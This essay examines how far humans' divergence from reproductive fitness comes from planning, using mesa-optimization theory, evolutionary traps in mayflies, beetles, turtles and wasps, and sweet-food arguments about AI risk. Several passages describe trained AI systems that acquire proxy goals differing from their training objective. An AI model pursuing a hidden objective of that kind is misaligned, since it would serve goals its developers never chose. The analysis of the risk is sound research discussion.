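# Humans as partial optimizers: how much of our divergence from evolutionary fitness is planned, and what that says about AI risk

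## Why humans are the standard example of a learned optimizer

Humans are the usual example, in writing about artificial intelligence, of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Natural selection favoured the genes of those who left more descendants, and it produced an animal that sets goals and plans how to reach them. Spreading its genes is rarely one of those goals. People use contraception, take vows of celibacy and eat until it harms them. Researchers who worry about advanced AI see a warning in this, because training that rewards one thing might also produce a system that competently pursues something else.

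The example now appears in textbooks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls humans "a famous example" and lists pleasure, love and curiosity among the things people actually pursue. It then gives two cases where these pursuits diverge from leaving offspring: contraception, and a taste for sweet food that now makes people overweight. Someone who takes a pill every morning to avoid pregnancy is carrying out a plan, while someone who finishes a packet of biscuits in front of the television mostly isn't. Anyone who wants to learn about planning machines from the human case needs to know how much of the gap between human behaviour and reproductive success comes from planning.

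### Two optimizers and two objectives

The vocabulary for learned optimizers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no search, and the searching was done by the person who designed it. The cap has a job but no goal, so the job a process shaped a thing to do is distinct from any goal the thing itself pursues.

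Training a neural network is a search too, because the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that does the selecting the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. Often the result is only a network of well-tuned rules. It could also be a network that runs a search of its own, over plans for instance, and that they call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta", below instead of above). Its criterion is the mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective down; it is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\pi$ for its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, the arrangement looks like this:

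$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

The base objective scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training. The paper's toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

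Evolution illustrates the same pair. To a first approximation, natural selection is a base optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness. Most of the organisms it produces, including plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and run on heuristics that selection has fixed. Human behaviour comes partly from such heuristics and partly from goal-directed search in the brain, which lets people do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. People also tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population. When they do something new for their own reasons, they can score very badly on genetic fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a "possible example". In a footnote, they say they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny and present it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence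 proof. Whether it can support stronger conclusions is disputed.

The paper also has an account of why selection would produce planners in the first place. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power, one bit being enough to halve the range of candidates. It can put $f(x)$ of them into building a searcher that then applies $x$ bits of its own in every situation it meets. The remainder goes into tuning fixed responses, and that remainder has to cover all $N$ situations. Each situation gets

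$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. One more bit of search costs some amount of tuning, but the loss spreads over all $N$ situations, so the extra bit pays as long as it costs fewer than $N$ bits. Varied environments favour search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it is hard to disagree, though it does fit the broad contrast between plants and animals with nervous systems. It also has a consequence that matters for the human case. If each further bit of search gets more expensive, the best split can leave a good part of the budget in fixed responses. The model gives no reason to expect a creature that searches all the time.

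### Drives and proxies

Selection could in principle have given humans the goal of spreading their genes, and Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why it didn't. First, a human who cared only about genes would have to infer from scratch that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury help in the long run. A child would need to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Second, early humans couldn't observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of it, which is a lot to specify in a genome. Goals involving food and pain are easier to specify because they connect directly to the senses.

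People instead care about proxies, which are things a system pursues that correlated with the selection criterion in the past, as sweetness did with nutrition. Food, resources, company and mating were fairly easy to pursue directly, and all correlated well with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment. People pursue many proxies through drives, which are evolved motives, such as hunger or sexual desire, that work without any representation of why they evolved.

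Drives and planning often work together. Planning here means comparing possible actions by their predicted consequences before choosing one. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander gives the example of getting a slice of Swiss cheese out of his fridge. Evolution gave him hunger, which set the goal, but no instinct for opening fridges, so he used a little planning to work out how to get the cheese.

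### What a count of births leaves out

Inclusive genetic fitness is success at spreading one's genes relative to others in the population, through one's own offspring and through those of relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The word "relative" changes the arithmetic. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the simple case of asexual reproduction. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and has relative fitness $w_i$, its expected share in the next generation is

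$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the population average. Take two equally common types, one leaving three surviving offspring per individual and the other two. The average is 2.5, so the first type goes from 50% of the population to 60%. The second drops to 40%, even though it has doubled in number. If both types halved their output, the shares would come out exactly the same.

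A fall in a whole country's births therefore does not, by itself, lower any particular person's fitness. It is still evidence of divergence, the gap between what a system does and what would score best on the criterion that selected it. This is because most couples in such a country could apparently have raised their fitness relative to their neighbours by having more children, and few tried.

Births are also only the first step in spreading genes. Counting a person's births leaves out the children of relatives, and whether the person's own children grow up and have children themselves. Chance also affects how many offspring an individual has, which is one reason biologists define fitness as the average number of offspring that animals of a given design would produce. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used genealogies from two Swiss populations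 to estimate the genetic contribution of 2,230 people about ten generations after their birth, and found that lifetime reproductive success affects it. The number of grandchildren may be a better guide. In spotted hyenas, whose young inherit social advantages, *The legacy of privilege* (2026) reports that long-term genetic contribution correlated more strongly with the number of grandoffspring than with the number of offspring, both among 239 females and among 167 males.

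So a birth count is a rough, early measure of fitness. It is still usable because the gaps in question are large, often several children per woman, and because parish registers and statistical offices have recorded births for centuries, while nobody records inclusive fitness. Birth counts could be seriously misleading in a population where small families end up with more descendants than large ones, but that possibility needs separate evidence.

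### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists were arguing about whether people pursue fitness well before AI researchers took up the question. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, criticized colleagues who studied human customs by counting the offspring of those who followed them. Some of these colleagues supposed that a single rule, something like "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", lay behind the variety of customs. Symons replied that no such rule can exist in a mind, just as a chess program can't consist only of the instruction to win. Selection instead builds many specific mechanisms, each fitted to conditions that lasted long enough in the past to shape it. The human taste for sugar is one of these, whether or not it is useful today.

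Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, traced the mistaken view that every person strives for fitness to a confusion between selection and psychological mechanisms. Selection looks a little like goal-seeking because it involves feedback. Some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, in that they regulate behaviour until the world matches an internally represented state. People who confuse the two treat fitness, the apparent "goal" of selection, as the goal of these mechanisms.

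Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the point to readers interested in AI with *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose title he took from a line by Tooby and Cosmides. Taste buds once led people to scarce sugar and fat, and now lead them to ice cream. He compares taste buds to a screwdriver, whose purpose was in its designer's mind, not in the tool itself. He writes that nobody deliberately trying to maximize their genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

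If this is right, divergence doesn't require planning, because a mechanism can keep doing what it always did while its surroundings change. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, the problem comes from a brain searching for new behaviour that serves its own ends. Both can be true of the same species, and Symons gives examples of each. For old mechanisms in new surroundings, he cites the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which clearly harmed their health. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and wealthier Efe men are more likely to find wives. For deliberate choice, he cites modern industrial societies,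 where most people consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families.

The Efe case involves both craving and choice. Craving set the goal of the expedition, but the Efe could spend eleven hours pursuing it only because they could plan ahead.

### Barnett's objection

If humans mostly execute adaptations, they may not be optimizers in the 2019 sense. Matthew Barnett thought they were not. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), he noted that the definition requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, and that "Most optimization we do is implicit." Humans would then not count as mesa-optimizers, even though they are supposedly the prototype.

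In the comments under the post, he added that a brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the selection has already happened through the heuristics that brought those options to mind. He also doubted that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. He counted an objective as explicit only if someone could easily extract it, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very hard. He allowed that a person who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest is optimizing in the full sense, but walking around, looking for food, chatting and doing a job are mostly not like that.

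His other argument was that a system can go wrong in the relevant way without doing any search. He imagined a simple network trained to navigate a maze of chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good proxy for reward. The network can follow walls until it sees a key and then move towards it. It looks as if it wants keys, although it is only following a rule, and that rule can still make it act wrongly when the proxy stops matching the reward.

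Barnett seems to be right about the explicit objective. Nobody has found a place in the brain that stores a single function people use to score their options. But his point about search is narrower than it first appears, because Hubinger and colleagues never described humans as searching all the time. They wrote that human behaviour does not merely consist of heuristics and is "also" the result of goal-directed optimization, and they conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They were describing a mixture, but the definition they used classifies a system only as an optimizer or not.

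"Partial optimizer" is a better term for such a mixture. It means a system that uses search and planning for some of its behaviour and relies on drives, habits and rules for the rest. A partial optimizer doesn't need a single explicit objective, but it must sometimes compare predicted consequences, as humans clearly do. The border between planned and unplanned behaviour is blurred. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning depends on categories that ancestral conditions shaped, so when a person calmly weighs two options, those conditions may have shaped both the options and the person's feelings about them. Commenters under Barnett's post went on to debate whether a partial optimizer is also only partly dangerous.

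### What planning contributes, and how to find out

How much humans plan depends on how planning is measured. As a share of behaviour, counted by hours or by actions, it is probably small. Symons, quoting his own earlier book, described consciousness as "usually about the rare, the difficult, and the future", with everyday matters becoming habit. But decisions about children fit that description. Having a contraceptive implant fitted takes an afternoon and can prevent pregnancy for several years.

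The share of the divergence that would vanish without planning is therefore a separate quantity, and it may be much larger. Write $D$ for the gap as it stands and $D_0$ for the gap that would remain if nobody planned the behaviour in question. The share is

$$\frac{D - D_0}{D}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women in some population could raise eight children on average, do raise two, and would raise five if nobody planned births. The gap is six children, and planning accounts for three of them, or half. That share depends on the guess about the best achievable number. If it were ten instead of eight, the share would fall to three eighths. The difference of three children doesn't depend on that guess, so it is the more reliable figure to report.

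The fraction can also be negative, because planning may widen or narrow the gap. Couples who delay having children for their careers widen it, while couples who track ovulation to conceive, or dieters who keep biscuits out of the house, may narrow it. Planning also contributes a great deal to fitness. Parents who never looked ahead would have trouble keeping their children fed through a winter, so a person with no foresight would not reproduce more successfully than the rest of us. A useful comparison therefore removes planning from one kind of behaviour, such as the timing of births, and leaves it in place elsewhere.

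That suggests testing each case by adding or removing the ability to plan, or the means to carry out a plan, and seeing what changes. Animals that cannot plan show how far divergence goes without planning. Banning contraceptives or supplying them for free changes people's means while leaving their desires roughly the same. Fertility treatment gives people who plan to have children the means to do so. If births barely change when contraceptives become available, then a lack of contraceptives was not what kept families large.

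Testing the effect of planning by removing it has a known weakness. A government can remove a method of limiting births much more easily than it can remove foresight, and people who still want few children will look for another method. The jump in births after a ban therefore understates how much planning had reduced births, and if births gradually fall again while the ban is still in force, planning may be the cause.

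## Animals misled by cues, without planning

An animal can fail completely to reproduce without planning anything or having a goal that competes with reproduction. A female mayfly that lays her eggs on dry asphalt loses all of them, often on the only evening she has to reproduce. Her eyes respond to horizontally polarized light, which in the past came almost always from water but now also reflects off roads.

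Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for a changed environment in which a formerly reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) described the general case in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. The older term "ecological trap" covers only bad choices of habitat, whereas theirs covers any decision, including what to eat and whom to mate with. *Evolution of the polycrisis* points out that writers on human behaviour more often use the word "mismatch", though the idea is much the same.

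### How a trap works

No animal can check in advance how many offspring a choice will bring. It has to rely on a cue, something it can sense that has usually accompanied a good outcome. Individuals that respond quickly and strongly to the cue leave more offspring, so over many generations the response spreads and becomes more or less automatic. If the surroundings then change so that the cue appears without the outcome, the animal still responds, because its response never depended on representing the outcome. Fewer of its young survive as a result, but selection takes generations to act on that difference.

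*How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) distinguishes two grades of trap. In an equal-preference trap, the animal takes the bad option as readily as the good one, while in a severe trap it prefers the bad one. To demonstrate either, a researcher must show both what the animals choose and that those choosing the bad option survive or reproduce less well than others.

Many studies fall short of that. In *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, Robertson warned that much of the literature cited in support of ecological traps may be weak. He and Blumstein later reviewed 594 papers on traps and kept 43, covering 100 species. They counted only species whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed, so the number of sound studies is probably higher than 43. Good stories about traps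 still far outnumber sound studies, and one of the best known is among the less well supported.

### Exaggerated cues and the beer bottles

An animal's response to a cue often keeps growing when the cue is exaggerated beyond its natural range. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed this with models in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but they pecked even more eagerly at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks nothing like a gull to humans. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant model egg rather than their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

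The likely explanation is that natural eggs vary only within a limited range of sizes. Within that range, a bird that always prefers the larger egg behaves the same as one that does so only up to a sensible size, so selection could not favour the second. The agent trained in mazes with red doors had the same problem, because its training never separated redness from doors.

The beer-bottle beetles seem to be a natural case of this. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. The bottles were "stubbies", squat and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. Female jewel beetles are also golden brown and covered in small bumps, and are much bigger than the males, so a stubby would look like an enormous female to a male searching from the air.

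Gwynne and Rentz then put four stubby beer bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which quotes their paper, two of the bottles had attracted beetles within half an hour, and a total of six males mounted them. None left until the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. Crew adds in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that a dead male, covered in ants, lay about an inch from that bottle, and that the males ignored bottles of other shades.

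Four bottles and six beetles are enough to show that the males were attracted to the bottles and persisted, but not how many fewer offspring the beetles had. Gwynne and Rentz wrote only that bottles "potentially" interfere with mating. Later accounts made stronger claims. KUNC reported that the brewers removed the bumps after hearing that their bottles were harming the beetle population, and that beetle life then went back to normal. Robertson and Blumstein also credit a change in the bottle with ending the trap.

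Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, treats the brewers' concern for the beetles as a rumour. She reports that the bottles were not considered a threat to the species' survival, because most of the bush has no bottles. Newer stubbies are darker and smoother and presumably less attractive, but males still make this kind of mistake. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park watched dozens of males try to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

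### Mayflies on the road

The mayfly evidence is much better. Light reflected from a smooth water surface is horizontally polarized, meaning that it vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane. Mayflies can detect this polarization, although people can't. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, suspected that asphalt also reflects horizontally polarized light. They tested this beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where a road runs within a few metres of the water.

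The researchers laid one-by-two-metre test sheets on the road and changed their positions at random. They then counted the insects landing on a patch ten centimetres square in thirty seconds. Over one evening in May 1996, fourteen counts of one species totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. To test whether colour alone explained the difference, they compared shiny black plastic with matt black cloth the next year. In five counts of a second species, 241 insects landed on the plastic and one on the cloth. Warmth doesn't explain the choice either, because the sheets in the earlier trials did not differ in temperature.

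The mayflies behaved over the road as they normally do over water. Females flew back and forth above the smooth, dark patches of asphalt, turned back at the edges, touched the surface several times and then landed to lay their eggs. An egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die when laid on a road.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes two such responses working together. Females of this species fly upstream before laying, which makes up for the distance the current will carry their eggs and larvae. At a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary, lamps drew them up from the river and over asphalt that reflected polarized light. Females made up 99% of the bodies on the road. Some landed at once, laid their eggs and died within about fifteen minutes.

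To check that polarized and unpolarized light each attract mayflies on their own, Szaz and colleagues placed a source of each above the river and identified about 150,000 mayflies in photographs. On average, the polarized light attracted five to ten times as many as the unpolarized light. Ordinary torches also drew mayflies out of their flight paths, and the insects followed the beam when someone moved it.

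### Turtles and the brighter horizon

Sea turtles mostly hatch at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is over the sea. Near a town, the brighter light may come from a car park inland. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, followed the tracks from 1,048 nests on a built-up stretch of Florida's coast between 2018 and 2023. At 377 nests (36%), at least five hatchlings had gone the wrong way. In those nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings went astray, and 39% of those eventually reached the water.

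If the nests were of similar size, roughly one hatchling in eight went the wrong way and never reached the sea. That is a heavy loss, though far smaller than the mayfly's total loss. The estimate comes from tracks in the sand, some of which people or weather had partly erased, and the survey had no unlit beach for comparison. But hatchlings went astray more often on nights with less moonlight, when artificial lights stand out more, which fits the usual explanation.

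*Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (Thums, Whiting and colleagues, 2016) compares how green turtle hatchlings in Western Australia moved with and without artificial light once they had reached the water. The researchers attached tiny transmitters to 40 hatchlings and released half of them while a 400-watt lamp shone from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks led towards it. The hatchlings released with the lamp on spent an average of 19.5 minutes in the shallow tracking area, against 15.8 minutes for the others. Fish and sharks hunt in the shallows, so the extra minutes are probably dangerous, but the experiment didn't measure deaths.

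Disorientation by artificial lights kills thousands of sea turtle hatchlings in Florida each year, according to the state wildlife agency's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*. The effect on turtle numbers is harder to establish because turtles take decades to mature, so a loss of hatchlings now might not appear among nesting females for a very long time (*Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*).

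### Wasps that learn, a little

Tongue orchids in Australia attract male wasps by resembling female wasps, and the males carry pollen from flower to flower. Orchids that fool more wasps set more seed, so this misleading cue is a product of selection rather than of a sudden change people made to the surroundings.

Biologists used to think the deception did the wasp negligible harm. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) showed that males frequently ejaculate on the flowers. *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett) later found that males had about 50,000 sperm cells on average and released roughly a tenth of them in one encounter. Males allowed to mate with a flower had significantly less sperm afterwards than males kept away from the flowers.

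The wasps do become less eager. Weinstein, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Behaviour of sexually deceived ichneumonid wasps and its implications for pollination*, presented cut flowers to 240 males at a site in Perth where the orchid does not grow. Of the males that landed, 34% tried to copulate on the first visit, 22% on the second and 11% on the third, though the last figure is based on only 18 wasps. This looks like learning, but its effect is limited. In a separate test, Weinstein and colleagues marked wasps that had touched the pollen-bearing part of a flower, and half of them returned within a week and touched it again.

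Males from places where the orchids grow release less sperm on a flower than inexperienced males do. Brunton Martin and colleagues consider several explanations. The males may have learned to avoid orchids, selection may have made them release less sperm, or they may save sperm because females seem plentiful.

Wasted sperm also harms the population less than one might expect, because in these wasps, as in bees and ants, unfertilized eggs develop into sons. A female who misses a mating because the males are busy with flowers can still have sons, and Gaskett and colleagues note that these extra sons may pollinate more orchids. A biologist would have to count offspring to know how much the behaviour reduces fitness.

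### What limits the damage

In all these cases the error depends on a narrow cue. Matt black cloth hardly attracted mayflies, although it was as dark as the plastic. Conservationists can use this dependence to protect animals. Robertson and Blumstein describe solar panels that aquatic insects mistook for water until engineers added a grid of white lines. Lamps at the foot of a bridge keep female Danube mayflies near the river, where they lay their eggs successfully.

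Such fixes work because the animal does not try to get around them. When Szaz and colleagues switched off their torches, the swarms in the beams broke up at once and the insects went back to the lamps on the bridge. The Efe smokers, by contrast, walked for hours to get their tobacco. A jewel beetle with no bottle nearby does not go looking for one, though it may well respond to an orange vest if it comes across one. So people can easily block a fixed response once they know the cue, but they may not know which other objects will trigger it.

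If nobody intervenes, selection may gradually weaken the response, but Schlaepfer and colleagues point out that the population will go extinct if its numbers fall below a critical size before the animals adapt. Robertson and Blumstein cite the loss of a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly and of one of the last two populations of an endangered lizard in Israel. People had planted trees in the lizard's habitat, which gave predatory birds somewhere to perch.

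About half of the species that Robertson and Blumstein list as trapped are endangered. They interpret this figure cautiously because biologists who study rare animals will find traps in those species.

### Escapes by learning and by evolution

Nearly all animals can learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that they often can't learn to escape these traps, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, or improve on a choice it makes only once. An adult Danube mayfly, for example, is dead by the morning after it emerges. Other animals never see the results of their choices. A frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves won't find out if the pond dries up and the tadpoles die.

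Animals can also learn to follow a misleading cue. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish is easy to get, but it is poor food for their chicks. Each trip rewards the parent, so it keeps following the boats.

The northern quoll, a small marsupial predator, is a more hopeful case. People introduced poisonous cane toads to Australia, and a quoll that eats a large one dies. But a quoll that eats a small toad first may only become ill, and if it survives, it avoids large toads as well.

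Populations can also escape a trap by evolving. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, describe evolution and learning as the two ways native animals can respond to invaders. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that Australian black snakes from areas with cane toads were more resistant to the toads' poison than snakes from toad-free areas, and less willing to eat toads. They tried to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey and failed, which suggests that the change was inherited. It took fewer than 23 generations.

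Selection does not always work that fast. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites for ten generations under three regimes that selected for different choices of host plant. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at the start and still did at the end, by which time the preference had become harmful. Selection can also endanger a population by adapting it closely to conditions that do not last. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) reported that cattle ranching had made an introduced plantain a better food plant than the native one for the checkerspot butterflies, which evolved to depend on it. When the ranchers removed their cattle, tall grass smothered the plantain and the butterfly population died out.

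### Whether these animals really plan nothing

Some animals do seem to plan, so we can't assume that all of this behaviour is unplanned just because animals do it. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues reported in 2007 that western scrub-jays, members of the crow family, stored more food in a compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. A year earlier, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found that bonobos and orangutans saved a tool for use up to fourteen hours later. Sceptics think simpler kinds of learning could explain some of these results. Still, some wild chimpanzees have learned to deactivate hunters' snares, a kind of obstacle that a mayfly could not deal with.

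The claim that an animal did not plan therefore applies to a particular behaviour and has to be argued case by case. The argument is strong for the mayflies, because their choices followed polarization when colour and temperature stayed the same, and their behaviour can be explained without any prediction about eggs. Turtle hatchlings have had no experience from which to predict anything. The wasps are a less simple case because they adjust with practice, but an animal can lose interest in a flower without comparing the consequences of visiting it and leaving it. On this evidence, none of the fitness gap in these cases comes from planning.

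An animal that can plan its meals, such as a jay, might still be unable to plan its offspring. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues that only humans know that sex produces babies. The connection would be hard for a chimpanzee to discover, because a female mates many times, often with several males, for each infant she bears, and gives birth about eight months after conception. Nothing she can see links a particular mating to the infant. People can reason about causes they can't observe, and once somebody has worked out the connection, they can tell everyone else.

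Some animals behave as if they knew that mating produces young. Male house mice often kill pups they come across, but a male that has mated stops doing so around the time his own litter would be born. Glenn Perrigo, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues kept mated males under artificial days that were shorter or longer than 24 hours. The males stopped killing after a certain number of light-dark cycles, regardless of how many hours had passed. An internal counter that starts at mating would produce this result without the mouse needing to know where pups come from.

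This supports Dunsworth but doesn't prove her right. A chimpanzee might have the knowledge even if a mouse can manage without it, and it is hard to test an animal that can't answer questions. An animal that kept mating while deliberately avoiding pregnancy would be evidence against her. Some monkeys eat plants containing oestrogen-like compounds, which may affect their fertility, but nobody has shown that they eat the plants for that purpose.

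If Dunsworth is right, other animals can seek or refuse a mate, and some may plan how to get one, but none can decide how many young to have. Many do have fewer in a bad year, but their hormones and body condition cause this.

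## Sweet and fatty food

Newborn babies like sweet tastes and reject bitter ones without being taught, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. These preferences were a good guide to eating when sweet things were mainly fruit and honey, but they are a poor one in a supermarket. The human sweet tooth therefore looks a lot like the mayfly's attraction to polarized light, which draws it to roads. However, people developed ice cream in order to sell it, whereas roads attract mayflies by accident.

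### Ice cream and sucralose

Food may be the most common example in comparisons between AI training and evolution. It features prominently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the comparison as the claim that, just as evolution produced humans who crave ice cream and Doritos, training that favours helpful and honest AI systems could produce a system with strange goals.

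The book also uses the example of sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that selection gave people a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for energy itself, so once they had more control over their surroundings, they could make something with the taste but no energy. Sucralose is a clearer example than ice cream because ice cream would still nourish a starving person.

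In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares claimed that anyone watching humans in their ancestral environment would have seen them eating more or less what they needed. The only hint of trouble might have been how they behaved around honeycomb. He said the gap between what people wanted and what was good for them stayed small until they were "smart enough to make more options for themselves". On his account, intelligence greatly increased the harm that an existing taste for sugar could do.

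The book also uses this example to argue that such outcomes are hard to foresee. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that natural selection produced it, and that few would have predicted ice cream or sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who know that humans evolved to seek fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might reasonably guess that we would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes.

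*And it was surprisingly good* describes how a blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it with honey and salt to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers. Six of them rated it out of ten and also rated ice cream from memory. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally, and both foods averaged 8.5. The raters were few and were curious enough to eat bear fat, so their scores are weak evidence about people in general. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that supermarkets don't sell bear fat, and other commenters pointed out that cows are far easier to farm than bears.

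I think the commenters' point matters more than the ratings do.

The aliens seem to have been roughly right about the human drive to eat sweet and fatty food but wrong about the supply. What people eat depends on their tastes and on what others can produce and sell cheaply.

### The eater and the manufacturer

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes a person want more food like what they just ate. Yudkowsky then traces a chain from wanting chocolate to planning to eat it, eating it, getting fat, getting fewer dates and having fewer children. The person plans only to get chocolate, much like the trip to the fridge in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, and does not plan to get fat or have fewer children.

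The drive also doesn't correct itself when the results are bad. In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor point out that if taste buds pursued fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Yudkowsky notes that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find. He argues that competition pushes companies towards such products. A company can take its rivals' customers by making its product slightly more tempting than theirs, even after the product has begun to harm the people who buy it. Companies have no equally strong reason to make food healthy, because people can't taste whether it is.

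Yudkowsky offers this as an economic argument, without data on how food companies work. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't require anyone to intend that customers overeat. A company that compares recipes by their expected sales is planning, but its goal is profit, and the customer's weight is a side effect. A company could also try many recipes and keep those that sell, which would be closer to natural selection than to design. Tongue orchids, for example, exploit the drives of wasps, though neither the orchid nor the wasp plans anything.

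### Two feeding trials

If manufactured food works on evolved drives, people should eat more when they get it, even if they don't intend to. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested this on 20 adults who lived in a research clinic for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers provided about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets were closely matched for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

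People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained an average of 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

The details fit the ice cream story less well. Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and ate almost the same amount of sugar on each, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the other. The additional calories came from fat and other carbohydrates. People also took in about 17 kilocalories more per minute at ultra-processed meals. Hall and colleagues suggest that softer food is easier to chew and swallow, so people eat more of it before they feel full. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also contained about 85% more calories per gram.

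Another possibility is that people eat until they get enough protein. The ultra-processed diet offered slightly less protein, and people ate nearly the same amount of it on both diets, as this idea predicts. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the calorie difference. So several evolved mechanisms may have contributed, and a craving for sweetness probably wasn't the main one. The trial is still good evidence of unplanned overeating, because the participants ate far more without reporting more hunger or liking the food better.

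These mechanisms do respond to calories to some extent. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories with each day. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed the meals from the same trial and concluded that people show some sensitivity to calories in energy-rich meals. Another reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, credits people with a "nutritional intelligence". Both are consistent with the idea that the old mechanisms work reasonably well on the kinds of food they evolved with. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* warns against projecting long-term weight from such a short trial.

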